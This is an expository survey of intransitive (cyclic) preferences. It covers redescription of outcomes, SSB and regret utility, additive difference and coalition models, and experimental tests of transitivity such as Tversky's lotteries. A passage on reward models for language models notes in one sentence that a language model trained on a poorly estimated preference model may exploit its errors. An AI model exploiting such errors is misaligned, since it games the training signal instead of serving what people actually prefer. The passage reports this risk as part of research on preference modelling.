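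This is also the main critics' objection to it. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) uses "Humean", after David Hume, for someone who believes that no single preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of your finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and intransitive ones are the standard example. Broome thinks this position is unstable. Transitivity restricts what people may choose only if his rule is added, but the rule makes some individual preferences irrational, such as a preference between two outcomes that differ only in their wording. A moderate Humean therefore has to accept either that a single preference can be irrational or that no combination of preferences is.

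Mamou replies on behalf of the moderate Humean. A textbook description of a bet on the colour of a ball is meant to include everything the agent cares about, so we assume that the agent isn't also hoping for a pretty colour. Decision theory is then used to check whether the agent's preferences are consistent under that description. Maurice is irrational if he says that three outcomes cover everything he cares about, but not if he says that it takes four, and he can't say both. A separate theory is needed to settle which description is right, and Mamou thinks a moderate Humean can accept limits on the answer without changing decision theory.

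I think this moves the problem to a separate theory without solving it. Mamou admits that this theory doesn't exist yet, and that Broome's kind of argument might succeed within it. Until someone develops the theory, a person who makes Maurice's choices can avoid the charge of irrationality by distinguishing a fourth outcome.

Mamou also considers whether a different decision theory could avoid the choice of description. In the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, people have preferences among propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

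Des(home) = Des(home, as a coward) × P(coward | home) + Des(home, not as a coward) × P(not a coward | home)

Maurice gives staying home a utility of 0 if it is cowardly and 3 if it isn't, so its desirability is three times the probability that it isn't cowardly. When his friend suggests Rome, this probability is 1, so home gets 3 and beats Rome's 2. When his friend suggests the mountains, it is 0, so home gets 0 and loses to the mountains' 1. If he expects either suggestion with equal probability, home gets 1.5, which is between the mountains' 1 and Rome's 2. Jeffrey's theory therefore explains all of Maurice's choices by a change in his beliefs about whether staying home would be cowardly. But this works only because we let cowardice affect desirability, and Mamou concludes that the theory adds nothing about whether Maurice is rational.

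### Asking what the agent cares about

James Dreier thinks that Broome's rule is too strict, and that Maurice may have his preferences as long as he has reasons for them. In Mamou's account, Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers home-having-turned-down-Rome to the mountains, a choice he can never face. If he does, he cares about how staying home relates to the alternative, and the tag is legitimate. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational.

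Mamou has two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, but going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She has no special feelings about staying home after turning down Rome, and would still rather ski. So she fails the test, although her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer staying home after turning down Rome over going to the mountains. She passes, but her choices come from how she feels about Rome when she could have stayed home, not from the preference being tested.

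The case of Mauricette mostly shows that Dreier asked her about the wrong pair. Her consistent ranking splits Rome and leaves home whole:

Rome (having turned down the mountains) ≻ the mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome (having turned down home)

We could ask her whether she prefers the first of these to home, and she would say yes. But we had to know about the homesickness to know that this was the right question. Dreier could require people to check every such comparison, but Mamou thinks that would be an implausible burden.

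Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, starts instead from people's reasons for their preferences. As Mamou presents his view, people are moved by the properties of outcomes, not by outcomes as such. Someone may want to go to the cinema tonight for the film and also not want to go because it would disappoint his mother, though both attitudes concern the same evening. Decision theory takes preferences among outcomes as given and doesn't say when two outcomes are the same, so Pettit thinks it has to rely on our everyday understanding of what people want. A tag is then legitimate when it stands for a property that the agent cares about. Mamou finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported. The criterion is also open to an obvious abuse, because "being what Maurice would choose from this menu" is a property too, and if Maurice cares about it, we are back to the ones and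 zeros.

Still, a property like cowardice has an advantage over a menu tag because it applies to menus we haven't tried. Suppose that staying home is cowardly whenever the mountains are available, but going to Rome never is. If Maurice can choose among all three destinations, staying home is then cowardly, so he ranks Rome first, then the mountains, then home, and should pick Rome. This description allows ten of the 24 possible patterns of choice, compared with six for an ordinary ranking and all 24 for menu tags. It fits Maurice's choices from pairs, as any description with a fourth outcome would, but it would be wrong if he picked the mountains or home from all three.

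### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in 1993 that most people find easier to accept than Maurice's. At dinner, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the big apple and the small one, you take the small one to be polite, so your choices form a cycle.

Nobody would call you irrational, and most of the proposed standards allow the tag that separates taking the big apple from taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one. It meets Broome's standard because it can be rational to prefer not being greedy, and Pettit's because you care about being polite. With the tag added, the second option ranks last. Sen also described a guest who takes nothing when there is one apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices don't form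 a cycle, but no fixed utilities for "an apple" and "nothing" can explain both choices unless she is indifferent between them. The same kind of tag helps here by separating taking an apple from taking an apple and leaving the bowl empty.

A critic can object that politeness is a feature of how you chose, while a utility function is supposed to evaluate what you got. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes a more general objection, that redescription stretches the idea of a genuine property of an outcome. It also describes a framework by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that sorts properties into those of the option itself (such as the apple's taste), those that relate the option to its context (such as being the bigger of two apples), and those of the context alone. A theorist can then state explicitly which kinds to allow.

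In Sen's example the objection has an easy answer, since your choice determines what your friend eats as well as what you eat. It would be harder to answer if your friend had already eaten and was going to throw the other apple away. If you would then take the big apple, your concern in the original example was your friend's dessert, and we can describe the outcomes by who eats what. If you would still take the small one, you were concerned about looking or being greedy, and the utility function has to include how the choice looks or whether it is greedy.

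## Generalised utility representations that allow cycles

Tagging outcomes removes Maurice's cycle by changing the options he chooses between. Several theories instead leave his three destinations as they are and represent his preferences with a different kind of function.

### A number for each pair of options

A two-argument preference function v gives a number to each ordered pair of options. The number is positive exactly when the agent strictly prefers x to y, and v(x, y) = −v(y, x), so it is zero when the agent is indifferent. For Maurice we can write

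v(home, Rome) = 1, v(Rome, mountains) = 2, v(mountains, home) = 3

An ordinary utility function corresponds to the special case

v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y)

In this case v(x, y) + v(y, z) + v(z, x) is zero for any three options, because each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A cycle requires all three values to be positive, and positive numbers can't add up to zero (Maurice's add up to 6), so no function of this form can represent a cycle.

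If someone can compare every pair of options, some function v represents their preferences. We can set v to 1 when they strictly prefer the first option, −1 when they strictly prefer the second and 0 when they are indifferent. But if the options are baskets of goods, this function can jump from −1 to 1 when a basket gains a few grains of rice. The economist Wayne Shafer proved in 1974 that a continuous v exists whenever the preferences are complete and continuous, even if they are intransitive. Continuity means roughly that a strict preference between two baskets survives any small enough change to either.

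Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, gives an example of Shafer's for baskets of three goods:

v(x, y) = √(x₂/y₁) − √(y₂/x₁) + ln x₃ − ln y₃

Adding more of any good to x always raises v(x, y), as it would for an ordinary shopper. But this shopper's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose basket 1 has quantities (1, 4, 1), basket 2 has (0.25, 4, 5) and basket 3 has (0.25, 1, 28). Then v(1, 2) is about 0.39, v(2, 3) about 0.28 and v(3, 1) about 0.33, so the shopper prefers basket 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

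### Extending the function to lotteries

Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility extends v to lotteries. For lotteries p and q,

V(p, q) = the sum over all outcomes x and y of p(x) × q(y) × v(x, y)

and the agent prefers p to q exactly when V(p, q) is positive. To calculate it, imagine drawing one outcome from p and another, independently, from q. V(p, q) is the average value of v over such draws. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping p and q reverses the sign, and "bilinear" means that V is an average with respect to each lottery.

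Suppose Maurice compares Rome with an even chance of home or the mountains. Then V = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½, so he prefers Rome. If v(x, y) were u(x) − u(y), V(p, q) would be EU(p) − EU(q), and the theory would be von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

We can measure v much as we measured the utilities of Maurice's sister. With the numbers above, Maurice is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of home and a 1/3 chance of the mountains, because 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. We can infer from this indifference that v(Rome, mountains) is twice v(home, Rome). He is also indifferent between home and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Rome and a 1/4 chance of the mountains, so v(mountains, home) is three times v(home, Rome). The unit is arbitrary, so we could use 10, 20 and 30 instead, but we can't add a constant as we can with VNM utilities, because v(x, x) has to stay at zero.

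In an SSB representation, these two answers imply that Maurice is indifferent between the mountains and a lottery with a 40% chance of home and a 60% chance of Rome, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. If he isn't, no SSB function represents his preferences. A function with menu tags never yields a prediction like this.

Fishburn proved that an agent has an SSB function if and only if their strict preferences satisfy three axioms:

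- Continuity, much as in the VNM theorem.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers p to both q and r, they prefer p to every mixture of q and r. The same goes for preferring both q and r to p, and for being indifferent between p and each of them.
- Symmetry: suppose that p ≻ q ≻ r and p ≻ r, and that q is exactly as good as an even mixture of p and r. If a chance λ of p (otherwise r) is as good as an even mixture of p and q, then a chance λ of r (otherwise p) is as good as an even mixture of r and q.

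Completeness still holds because of how Fishburn defines indifference, but he drops transitivity and replaces independence with convexity and symmetry. Symmetry is the least intuitive of the three axioms, but it is not an extra assumption in a case like Maurice's, because Fishburn shows that it follows from the other two for mixtures of three options in a cycle.

### Why independence brings back VNM utility

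Maurice prefers home to Rome. Now replace each with an even chance of that destination or the mountains. Under independence his preference should stay the same, but

V = ¼ × [v(home, Rome) + v(home, mountains) + v(mountains, Rome) + v(mountains, mountains)] = ¼ × (1 − 3 − 2 + 0) = −1

so he now prefers the lottery that includes Rome. The comparison between home and Rome accounts for only a quarter of the possible pairs of draws. In another half, one lottery yields the mountains and the other doesn't, and these pairs favour the lottery with Rome.

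The same thing happens with every cycle. Mix p and q with r, so that each lottery gives its original prize with chance λ and r otherwise. The comparison becomes

λ² × V(p, q) + λ(1 − λ) × [V(p, r) + V(r, q)]

If p ≻ q ≻ r ≻ p, then V(p, q) is positive and both terms in the square brackets are negative. When λ is small enough, the negative terms outweigh the positive one and the preference reverses. An SSB agent with a cycle therefore always violates independence. A similar argument covers failures of transitivity that involve indifference, so an SSB agent who satisfies independence satisfies all four VNM axioms. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, cite this as a limitation of SSB utility, since it can't describe someone who violates transitivity but satisfies the other VNM axioms.

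### A lottery that nothing beats

On a menu of all three destinations, Maurice prefers some alternative to each. But suppose the menu also includes every lottery over the three. Consider a 1/3 chance of home, a 1/2 chance of Rome and a 1/6 chance of the mountains. Its value of V against each destination is

- against home: 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0
- against Rome: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0
- against the mountains: 1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 = 0

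No destination beats this lottery, and no other lottery does either, because V against a lottery is an average of these three zeros. A lottery that nothing on the menu beats is called a maximal lottery. Each destination's chance in this one is the strength of the preference between the other two, divided by 6, the sum of the three strengths.

With finitely many options, there is always a lottery that an SSB agent likes at least as much as every other. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two players each name a destination, and the second pays the first v(x, y) dollars, where x is the first player's destination and y the second's. By the theorem, if the players may randomise, the largest average payment that the first can guarantee equals the smallest to which the second can limit it. Swapping the players' roles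 only reverses the sign of v, so if one player could guarantee a profit, both could, which is impossible. The guaranteed amount is therefore zero, and some lottery p achieves it, so V(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q.

A maximal lottery isn't necessarily better than any of the alternatives. Fishburn notes that in a cycle of three, it is also minimal. Maurice is indifferent between the lottery and every alternative, including each destination, and after the draw he will again prefer another destination to the one he has.

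The same mathematics applies to groups. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) imagine 100 delegates choosing among four proposals for dividing a national budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The fourth proposal, D, loses to A and C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10. Using these margins as v gives a maximal mixture of 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. Because a budget is divisible, the delegates can adopt this mixture without drawing lots. It gives education 25% of the money, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%.

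### Regret theory

SSB utility treats two lotteries as if their outcomes came from separate draws. In real choices, the same event often decides what every option would have paid. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed theories in which people anticipate how they will feel when they compare what they got with what they would have got. The agent prefers bet F to bet G when the sum of

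P(s) × v(F's prize in state s, G's prize in state s)

over all states s is positive. Here v measures the pleasure of having chosen the better prize, or the regret of having chosen the worse one.

For example, take three bets on one roll of a fair die:

| Bet | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| G | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| H | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Suppose regret grows faster than the amount missed. For example, let v be the square of the difference, with a minus sign for a loss. Compared with G, bet F pays $10 less in two states and $20 more in the third. The sum is ⅓ × (400 − 100 − 100), or about 67, so the agent prefers F. G differs from H by the same amounts in another order, and so does H from F, so the agent also prefers G to H and H to F, which completes a cycle.

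In VNM's theory these three bets are the same lottery, an equal chance of $0, $10 or $20, so an agent with VNM preferences is indifferent among them. The cycle doesn't depend on the lotteries being identical, because it remains if we raise the top prize to $21 in F and $22 in G.

If we rolled a separate die for each of the original bets, every combination of prizes would be equally likely and the agent would be indifferent. With separate draws, the formula for regret becomes the SSB formula. That doesn't rule out cycles, as Fishburn shows with an example about pay. Someone prefers a 90% chance of a 6% rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and prefers that to a 61% chance of a 10% rise. Yet they prefer the 61% chance of 10% to the 90% chance of 6%. Let v depend only on the difference between two rises, with values of 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8 for differences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. The first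 comparison is then

0.9 × 0.72 × (−1.2) + 0.9 × 0.28 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.72 × (−8) = 0.158

and the other two come to 0.046 and 0.139. All three are positive, although this person always prefers a larger certain rise to a smaller one. So preferences can be transitive over outcomes and cyclic over lotteries.

### Adding up differences between attributes

Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitivity contains a similar model for options with several attributes. In his additive difference model, the agent compares two options one attribute at a time and prefers x to y when

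φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0

Each uᵢ gives the value of a level of attribute i, and each φᵢ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. A difference counts equally in either direction, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d).

Suppose a tenant is choosing among three flats. The middle flat costs $150 a month more than the cheap one and is one point better in quality. The expensive flat costs another $150 and is another point better. The tenant counts rent differences at their dollar amount. A one-point difference in quality is barely noticeable to the tenant and counts for $100, but a two-point difference is striking and counts for $400. The tenant therefore prefers the cheap flat to the middle one by 150 − 100 = 50, and the middle flat to the expensive one by the same amount, but prefers the expensive flat to the cheap one by 400 − 300 = 100.

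Tversky proved which versions of the model are transitive when attributes can vary continuously. With one attribute, the model is always transitive. With two, it is transitive if and only if there is a positive number t for which φ₁(d) = φ₂(t × d) for every difference d. The tenant could therefore square differences on both attributes without creating a cycle, because the sum would be positive exactly when t times the difference in u₁ plus the difference in u₂ is positive. Such a tenant ranks flats by t × u₁ + u₂, which is an ordinary utility function. The actual tenant squares differences in quality but not in rent, so no t satisfies the condition.

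With three or more attributes, every φᵢ must be linear to rule out cycles, as the bets on the die show. Suppose the three states are attributes with a common φ, and the prizes are 0, d and d + e instead of $0, $10 and $20. Each comparison in the cycle F, G, H, F then has the value φ(d + e) − φ(d) − φ(e). If this value is positive, preferences cycle in that direction, and if it is negative, they cycle in reverse. Avoiding both requires φ(d + e) = φ(d) + φ(e) for all d and e, and an increasing function has this property only if it multiplies its argument by a constant. In regret theory, too, squaring is only one of many ways to produce a cycle.

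### Several rankings in one person

SSB utility gives up independence as well as transitivity. What remains of the VNM theorem if we drop only transitivity? Hara and colleagues answer this with sets of VNM utility functions that they call coalitions. They think of each function as one of the agent's "selves". For lotteries over a compact space of prizes, they prove that a preference relation is complete, continuous and satisfies independence if and only if there is a collection of coalitions with these two properties:

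- The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when every coalition contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.
- Any two coalitions have at least one function in common.

The theorem also requires the collection of coalitions to be compact, and each coalition to be compact and to contain all averages of its members. The agent strictly prefers p to q when every member of at least one coalition ranks p above q.

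Majority voting among three rankings is a simple example. Suppose that Maurice has a homebody's utilities, a sightseer's and an adventurer's:

| Utility function | Home | Rome | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homebody | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sightseer | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Adventurer | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the three coalitions consists of a pair of functions and their averages. Any two coalitions share a member. The homebody and the adventurer rank home above Rome, the homebody and the sightseer rank Rome above the mountains, and the sightseer and the adventurer rank the mountains above home. The majority's preferences therefore form Maurice's cycle, even though each function is transitive.

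This Maurice satisfies independence. If he has an even chance of the mountains either way, he still prefers home to Rome for the other half of the lottery, because mixing in the mountains doesn't change how any of the three functions ranks the two lotteries. The SSB Maurice made the opposite choice. The two representations give the same preference between every pair of destinations but different preferences between some lotteries, so we can't tell from the cycle alone which is right.

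If Maurice's cyclic preferences satisfy independence, he also has no maximal lottery. He prefers to move any chance of Rome to home, any chance of home to the mountains, and any chance of the mountains to Rome. Every lottery over the three destinations includes at least one of them, so he always prefers some other lottery to it. An SSB agent always has a maximal lottery, so this is a second proof that SSB utility with independence can't represent Maurice's cycle.

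Independence allows cycles, even though Fishburn showed that a similar condition on mixtures excludes them. That condition lets us combine two different preferences, such as home over Rome and Rome over the mountains, in one step. The independence axiom only lets us mix both sides of a single preference with the same lottery, and we would need transitivity to join two such steps.

Hara and colleagues also prove that, under the same three axioms, the agent has no strict cycles if and only if all the coalitions share at least one function. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, then p has a higher expected utility than q under the shared function, so that function is a one-way representation of the agent's preferences. Maurice's three pairs have no function in common.

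### Fitting these functions to comparisons

Any two-argument function on a finite set of options is the sum of a part that comes from a utility function and a purely cyclic part. Each destination's utility is its average v against all three destinations, including itself. Home gets (0 + 1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, and Rome and the mountains each get 1/3. Adding 2/3 to every utility gives home 0 and the others 1. Subtracting the differences between these utilities from Maurice's 1, 2 and 3 leaves 2, 2 and 2, a cycle with equal strength at each step.

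Preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. If we shrink the cyclic part of Maurice's preferences from 2 to ½, v(home, Rome) falls to −½, v(Rome, mountains) to ½ and v(mountains, home) to 1½. He then ranks Rome above the mountains and the mountains above home. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, make the same point about statistical data. A utility-like model can fail to fit a set of comparisons even when the preferences are transitive, since they become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates.

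People who train language models have a practical interest in this. They often use judgements about which of two responses is better to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers x to y at

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the difference in scores with a general function of the two responses that changes sign when they swap places. On cyclic preferences they constructed, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combined the two approaches by adding a cyclic term to the difference in scores, as in the decomposition of Maurice's preferences. With the small language model Gemma-2B-it, they reported a 1.23% improvement on RewardBench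 2, a standard test of models that judge responses.

That gain is weak evidence that the judgements contain cycles, because a model with an extra term can do better for other reasons. Huang and colleagues emphasise their model's performance on questions with several equally good answers, which are ties rather than cycles. Their tests with known cycles used synthetic data.

The added flexibility can also make preferences harder to estimate. A full table of comparisons among n options has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026), while a model with one score per option has n − 1. With ten options, that is 45 against 9. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers a case in which the true preferences do come from scores. The scoring model can use every comparison that involves a response to estimate its score, while an unrestricted model learns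 about each pair only from judgements of that pair. The unrestricted model can therefore make larger errors, which a language model trained to do well by its estimates may exploit. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) notes that two-argument models also need a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive when they are.

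### Whether these are utility functions

All of these functions represent cyclic preferences in the sense that we can recover the preferences from them by a stated rule. None is a VNM utility function over Maurice's three destinations. A utility function gives home a value that we can work out without knowing the alternative. With v, home is 1 better than Rome and 3 worse than the mountains, and it has no value apart from such comparisons. The decomposition does give each destination its own score (0, 1 and 1), but these scores put Rome above home, and Maurice prefers home to Rome.

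Some of the theories contain ordinary utility functions as parts. The regretful gambler has a consistent ranking of sums of money, the tenant has one for rent and another for quality, and each of Maurice's three "selves" has a complete VNM utility function. But none of these functions represents the person's overall preferences among the bets, flats or destinations. Calling v a "generalised utility function" is harmless as long as we don't conclude that Maurice has a utility function in the sense that his sister does.

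Another worry is that v only restates the preferences, as menu tags do. This is true when v takes only the values one, zero and minus one. But the more structured theories rule out some preferences, as the SSB prediction about Maurice's third answer shows. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) shows that under a mild restriction, even the general function rules out some choices. The paper assumes that adding goods to a basket always makes it compare better with any other, and that v(x, y) and v(y, x) are never both positive.

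In one of their examples, a shopper buys three different baskets at three sets of prices, spending $22 each time. The second basket would have cost only $13 when the shopper bought the first, as would the third when they bought the second, and the first when they bought the third. These purchases reveal a cycle, so a two-argument function can explain them but no utility function that increases with the quantity of each good can. A two-argument function can't explain a shopper who buys six units of one good for $6 when two units of another cost $4, and later buys the two units for $6 when the original six still cost $6. The first purchase shows a strict preference for the six units, and the second shows that the two units are at least as good. Aguiar and colleagues prove that a finite set of purchases fits a function of their kind if and only if no two of them conflict in this way.

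Even then, we may not be able to use the function to predict what the shopper will buy next. At some prices and budgets, the shopper may have no best choice, because no affordable basket is at least as good as all the others. One way to guarantee a best choice is to assume that preferences are complete, continuous and convex. Convex here means that if two baskets are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third.

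## Whether people's preferences are in fact intransitive

Functions that allow cycles help describe people only if some people have cyclic preferences. In most experiments, most people's choices fit transitive preferences. A minority repeatedly make cyclic choices, usually among lotteries that experimenters designed to produce cycles. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about how many of these people have cyclic preferences and how many have transitive preferences that change or that they sometimes fail to follow.

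Because people don't always make the same choice when offered the same options, researchers disagree about whether preferences are transitive. Someone who faces the same two lotteries 20 times may choose the first lottery 13 times and the second 7 times. Transitivity is a condition on preferences, so to test it with choices like these, researchers need an assumption about why the choices vary. The same data can count for or against transitivity, depending on that assumption.

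### Why cyclic choices don't prove cyclic preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell a story about a student called Jim, who lets his advisor choose where they meet. Out of 30 choices for each pair of places, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational. But she always picks the place closest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days:

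- Monday: alumni centre ≻ library ≻ coffee shop
- Wednesday: library ≻ coffee shop ≻ alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop ≻ alumni centre ≻ library

Each ranking is transitive. Two of the three put the alumni centre above the library, two put the library above the coffee shop, and two put the coffee shop above the alumni centre. That is why she chooses each place over the next in 2/3 of cases.

Jim was relying on weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. His advisor violates it without ever having a cyclic preference.

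People like her do satisfy another condition, the triangle inequality. Take any strict ranking of x, y and z, and count how many of these statements are true: x is above y, y is above z, z is above x. The answer is always one or two, because three would make a cycle and none would make the reverse cycle. If someone's ranking changes from one choice to the next, the average count must also lie between one and two:

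1 ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2

Here p(x,y) is the proportion of times the person chooses x over y. For Jim's advisor, the sum is exactly 2. The advisor of Jim's friend Bob picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Bob's advisor seems more consistent than Jim's, and he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices. A mixture could explain them only if he picked the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

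Bob's advisor could still have a single transitive ranking and make mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives a similar example. Someone always prefers x to y and y to z, but picks the wrong option 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. The probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x then sum to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality. The person could make the most mistakes between x and z, even though these two options are furthest apart in the ranking, if they were hard to compare.

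Mistakes can also hide a cycle. Suppose that Maurice always has his cyclic preferences but picks the wrong destination a third of the time. He then chooses home over Rome two-thirds of the time, and likewise Rome over the mountains and the mountains over home. These proportions are the same as for Jim's advisor and satisfy the triangle inequality.

Many older studies counted cycles, which can be very misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues compare two people who each have preferences among 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101. Both prefer larger numbers to smaller ones, with one exception each, so reversing a single preference would make either person's preferences transitive. The first person prefers 0 to 2, which creates one cycle of three objects. The second prefers 0 to 101, which creates 100 such cycles, one for each number in between.

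### Tversky's lotteries

The best-known experiment is in the 1969 paper by Tversky that also introduced the additive difference model. He used five lotteries, each of which pays a single prize or nothing:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky thought that people might choose between such lotteries by a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Under this rule, they first compare the chances of winning. If these differ by more than some threshold, they take the lottery with the better chance, and otherwise they take the one with the bigger prize. With a threshold of 2/24, someone who follows this rule prefers a to b and b to d, because the chances in each pair differ by no more than that and the first lottery has the bigger prize. But the chances in a and d differ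 by 3/24, so this person prefers d to a.

Whether someone who uses the rule has a cycle depends on their threshold. Someone with a threshold below 1/24 always chooses by the chance of winning and ranks the lotteries from e down to a. If the threshold is 4/24 or more, they always choose by the prize, which gives a ranking from a down to e. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* gives another example, with five lotteries whose lowest prizes differ by up to $16. Thresholds up to $4 or above $16 give transitive rankings, and any threshold in between gives at least one cycle. An experiment can therefore miss people who use the rule if the differences between its options are too large or too small for their thresholds.

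*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky selected his participants. In a first session, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring lotteries and three times between a and e. Eight mostly took the bigger prize when the lotteries were neighbours and the better chance when choosing between a and e. Tversky predicted that these eight would violate weak stochastic transitivity, and invited them back for five weekly sessions. They chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other choices mixed in, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

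Five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity by Tversky's statistical test. This was good evidence that cyclic choices can be predictable, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Tversky selected these eight for signs of a cycle and did not test the other ten.

### The same eight people, reanalysed

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test. When they corrected it, only one of the eight participants had choices that fitted weak stochastic transitivity poorly enough to reject it. Others have since analysed the same data with different methods, and Ranyard and colleagues report their results:

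| Analysis | Condition | Participants with evidence against it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| More accurate version of their test, in Ranyard and colleagues | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | Triangle inequality | At most 2 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
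| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Triangle inequality | 3 |

The analyses disagree partly because they test different conditions, but even for weak stochastic transitivity, the number of people found to violate it ranges from one to six. The first four analyses use significance tests, which reject a condition only if people who satisfied it would rarely produce choices that deviate so far from it. With 20 choices per pair, someone can have a mild cycle without the test rejecting transitivity. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober instead calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. They compared each transitive condition with a model that allowed any choice proportions, so the data could favor that model even where a significance test would not reject transitivity.

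Passing a significance test is therefore weak evidence of transitive preferences. In 2020 Ranyard and others found that a simplified additive difference model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted six of the eight participants well. Five of those six had passed Iverson and Falmagne's test, so their data fit both a model with cycles and a model without them.

Regenwetter and colleagues made the broadest case for transitivity. They reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals, including some designed to produce cycles, and tested the triangle inequality on many of the data sets. They found violations about as often as would be expected by chance from a test with a 5% false alarm rate. They concluded that preferences are generally transitive and that the evidence for intransitivity did not hold up.

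Analyses of people who faced versions of Tversky's lotteries are less favourable to transitivity. Earlier Bayesian analyses of four replications of his experiment found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. Ranyard and colleagues then fitted two models that allow cycles to the same data, the simplified additive difference model and a version of the lexicographic semiorder with some randomness. They could make predictions for only some of the participants, and for two-thirds of those, a model that violated weak stochastic transitivity fitted best.

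The two-thirds figure applies only to people whose other choices had let the researchers make a prediction, so it isn't the proportion of people in general who have cyclic preferences. But it is hard to explain all of the results by chance, since most of the people whose data strongly favoured the additive difference model with cycles also provided strong evidence against the transitive models.

### Regret and the direction of cycles

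Regret theory predicts that people will make cyclic choices and in which direction the cycles will go. In 1991 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden used the predicted direction to test whether random mistakes alone could explain the cycles. If so, it seems that cycles in the two directions should be about equally common. If the predicted direction is more common, mistakes don't seem to be the whole explanation.

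Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences plus random mistakes could explain the choices. To see how, suppose that everyone prefers x to y and y to z, and makes a mistake 25% of the time on every pair. To choose x over y, y over z and z over x, someone has to make one mistake. To make the reverse cycle, they have to make two:

- one mistake: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 14%
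- two mistakes: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 5%

One cycle is three times as common as the other, even though nobody has cyclic preferences and no pair is harder than the rest. A difference in frequency between the two directions therefore does not by itself establish cyclic preferences.

But the explanation works only if people make mistakes often. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of Sopher and Gigliotti's estimated error rates were above 25%, and that a theory becomes unsatisfying as the error rates it allows approach 50%. At 50%, people would be choosing at random, and we could learn nothing about their preferences from their choices.

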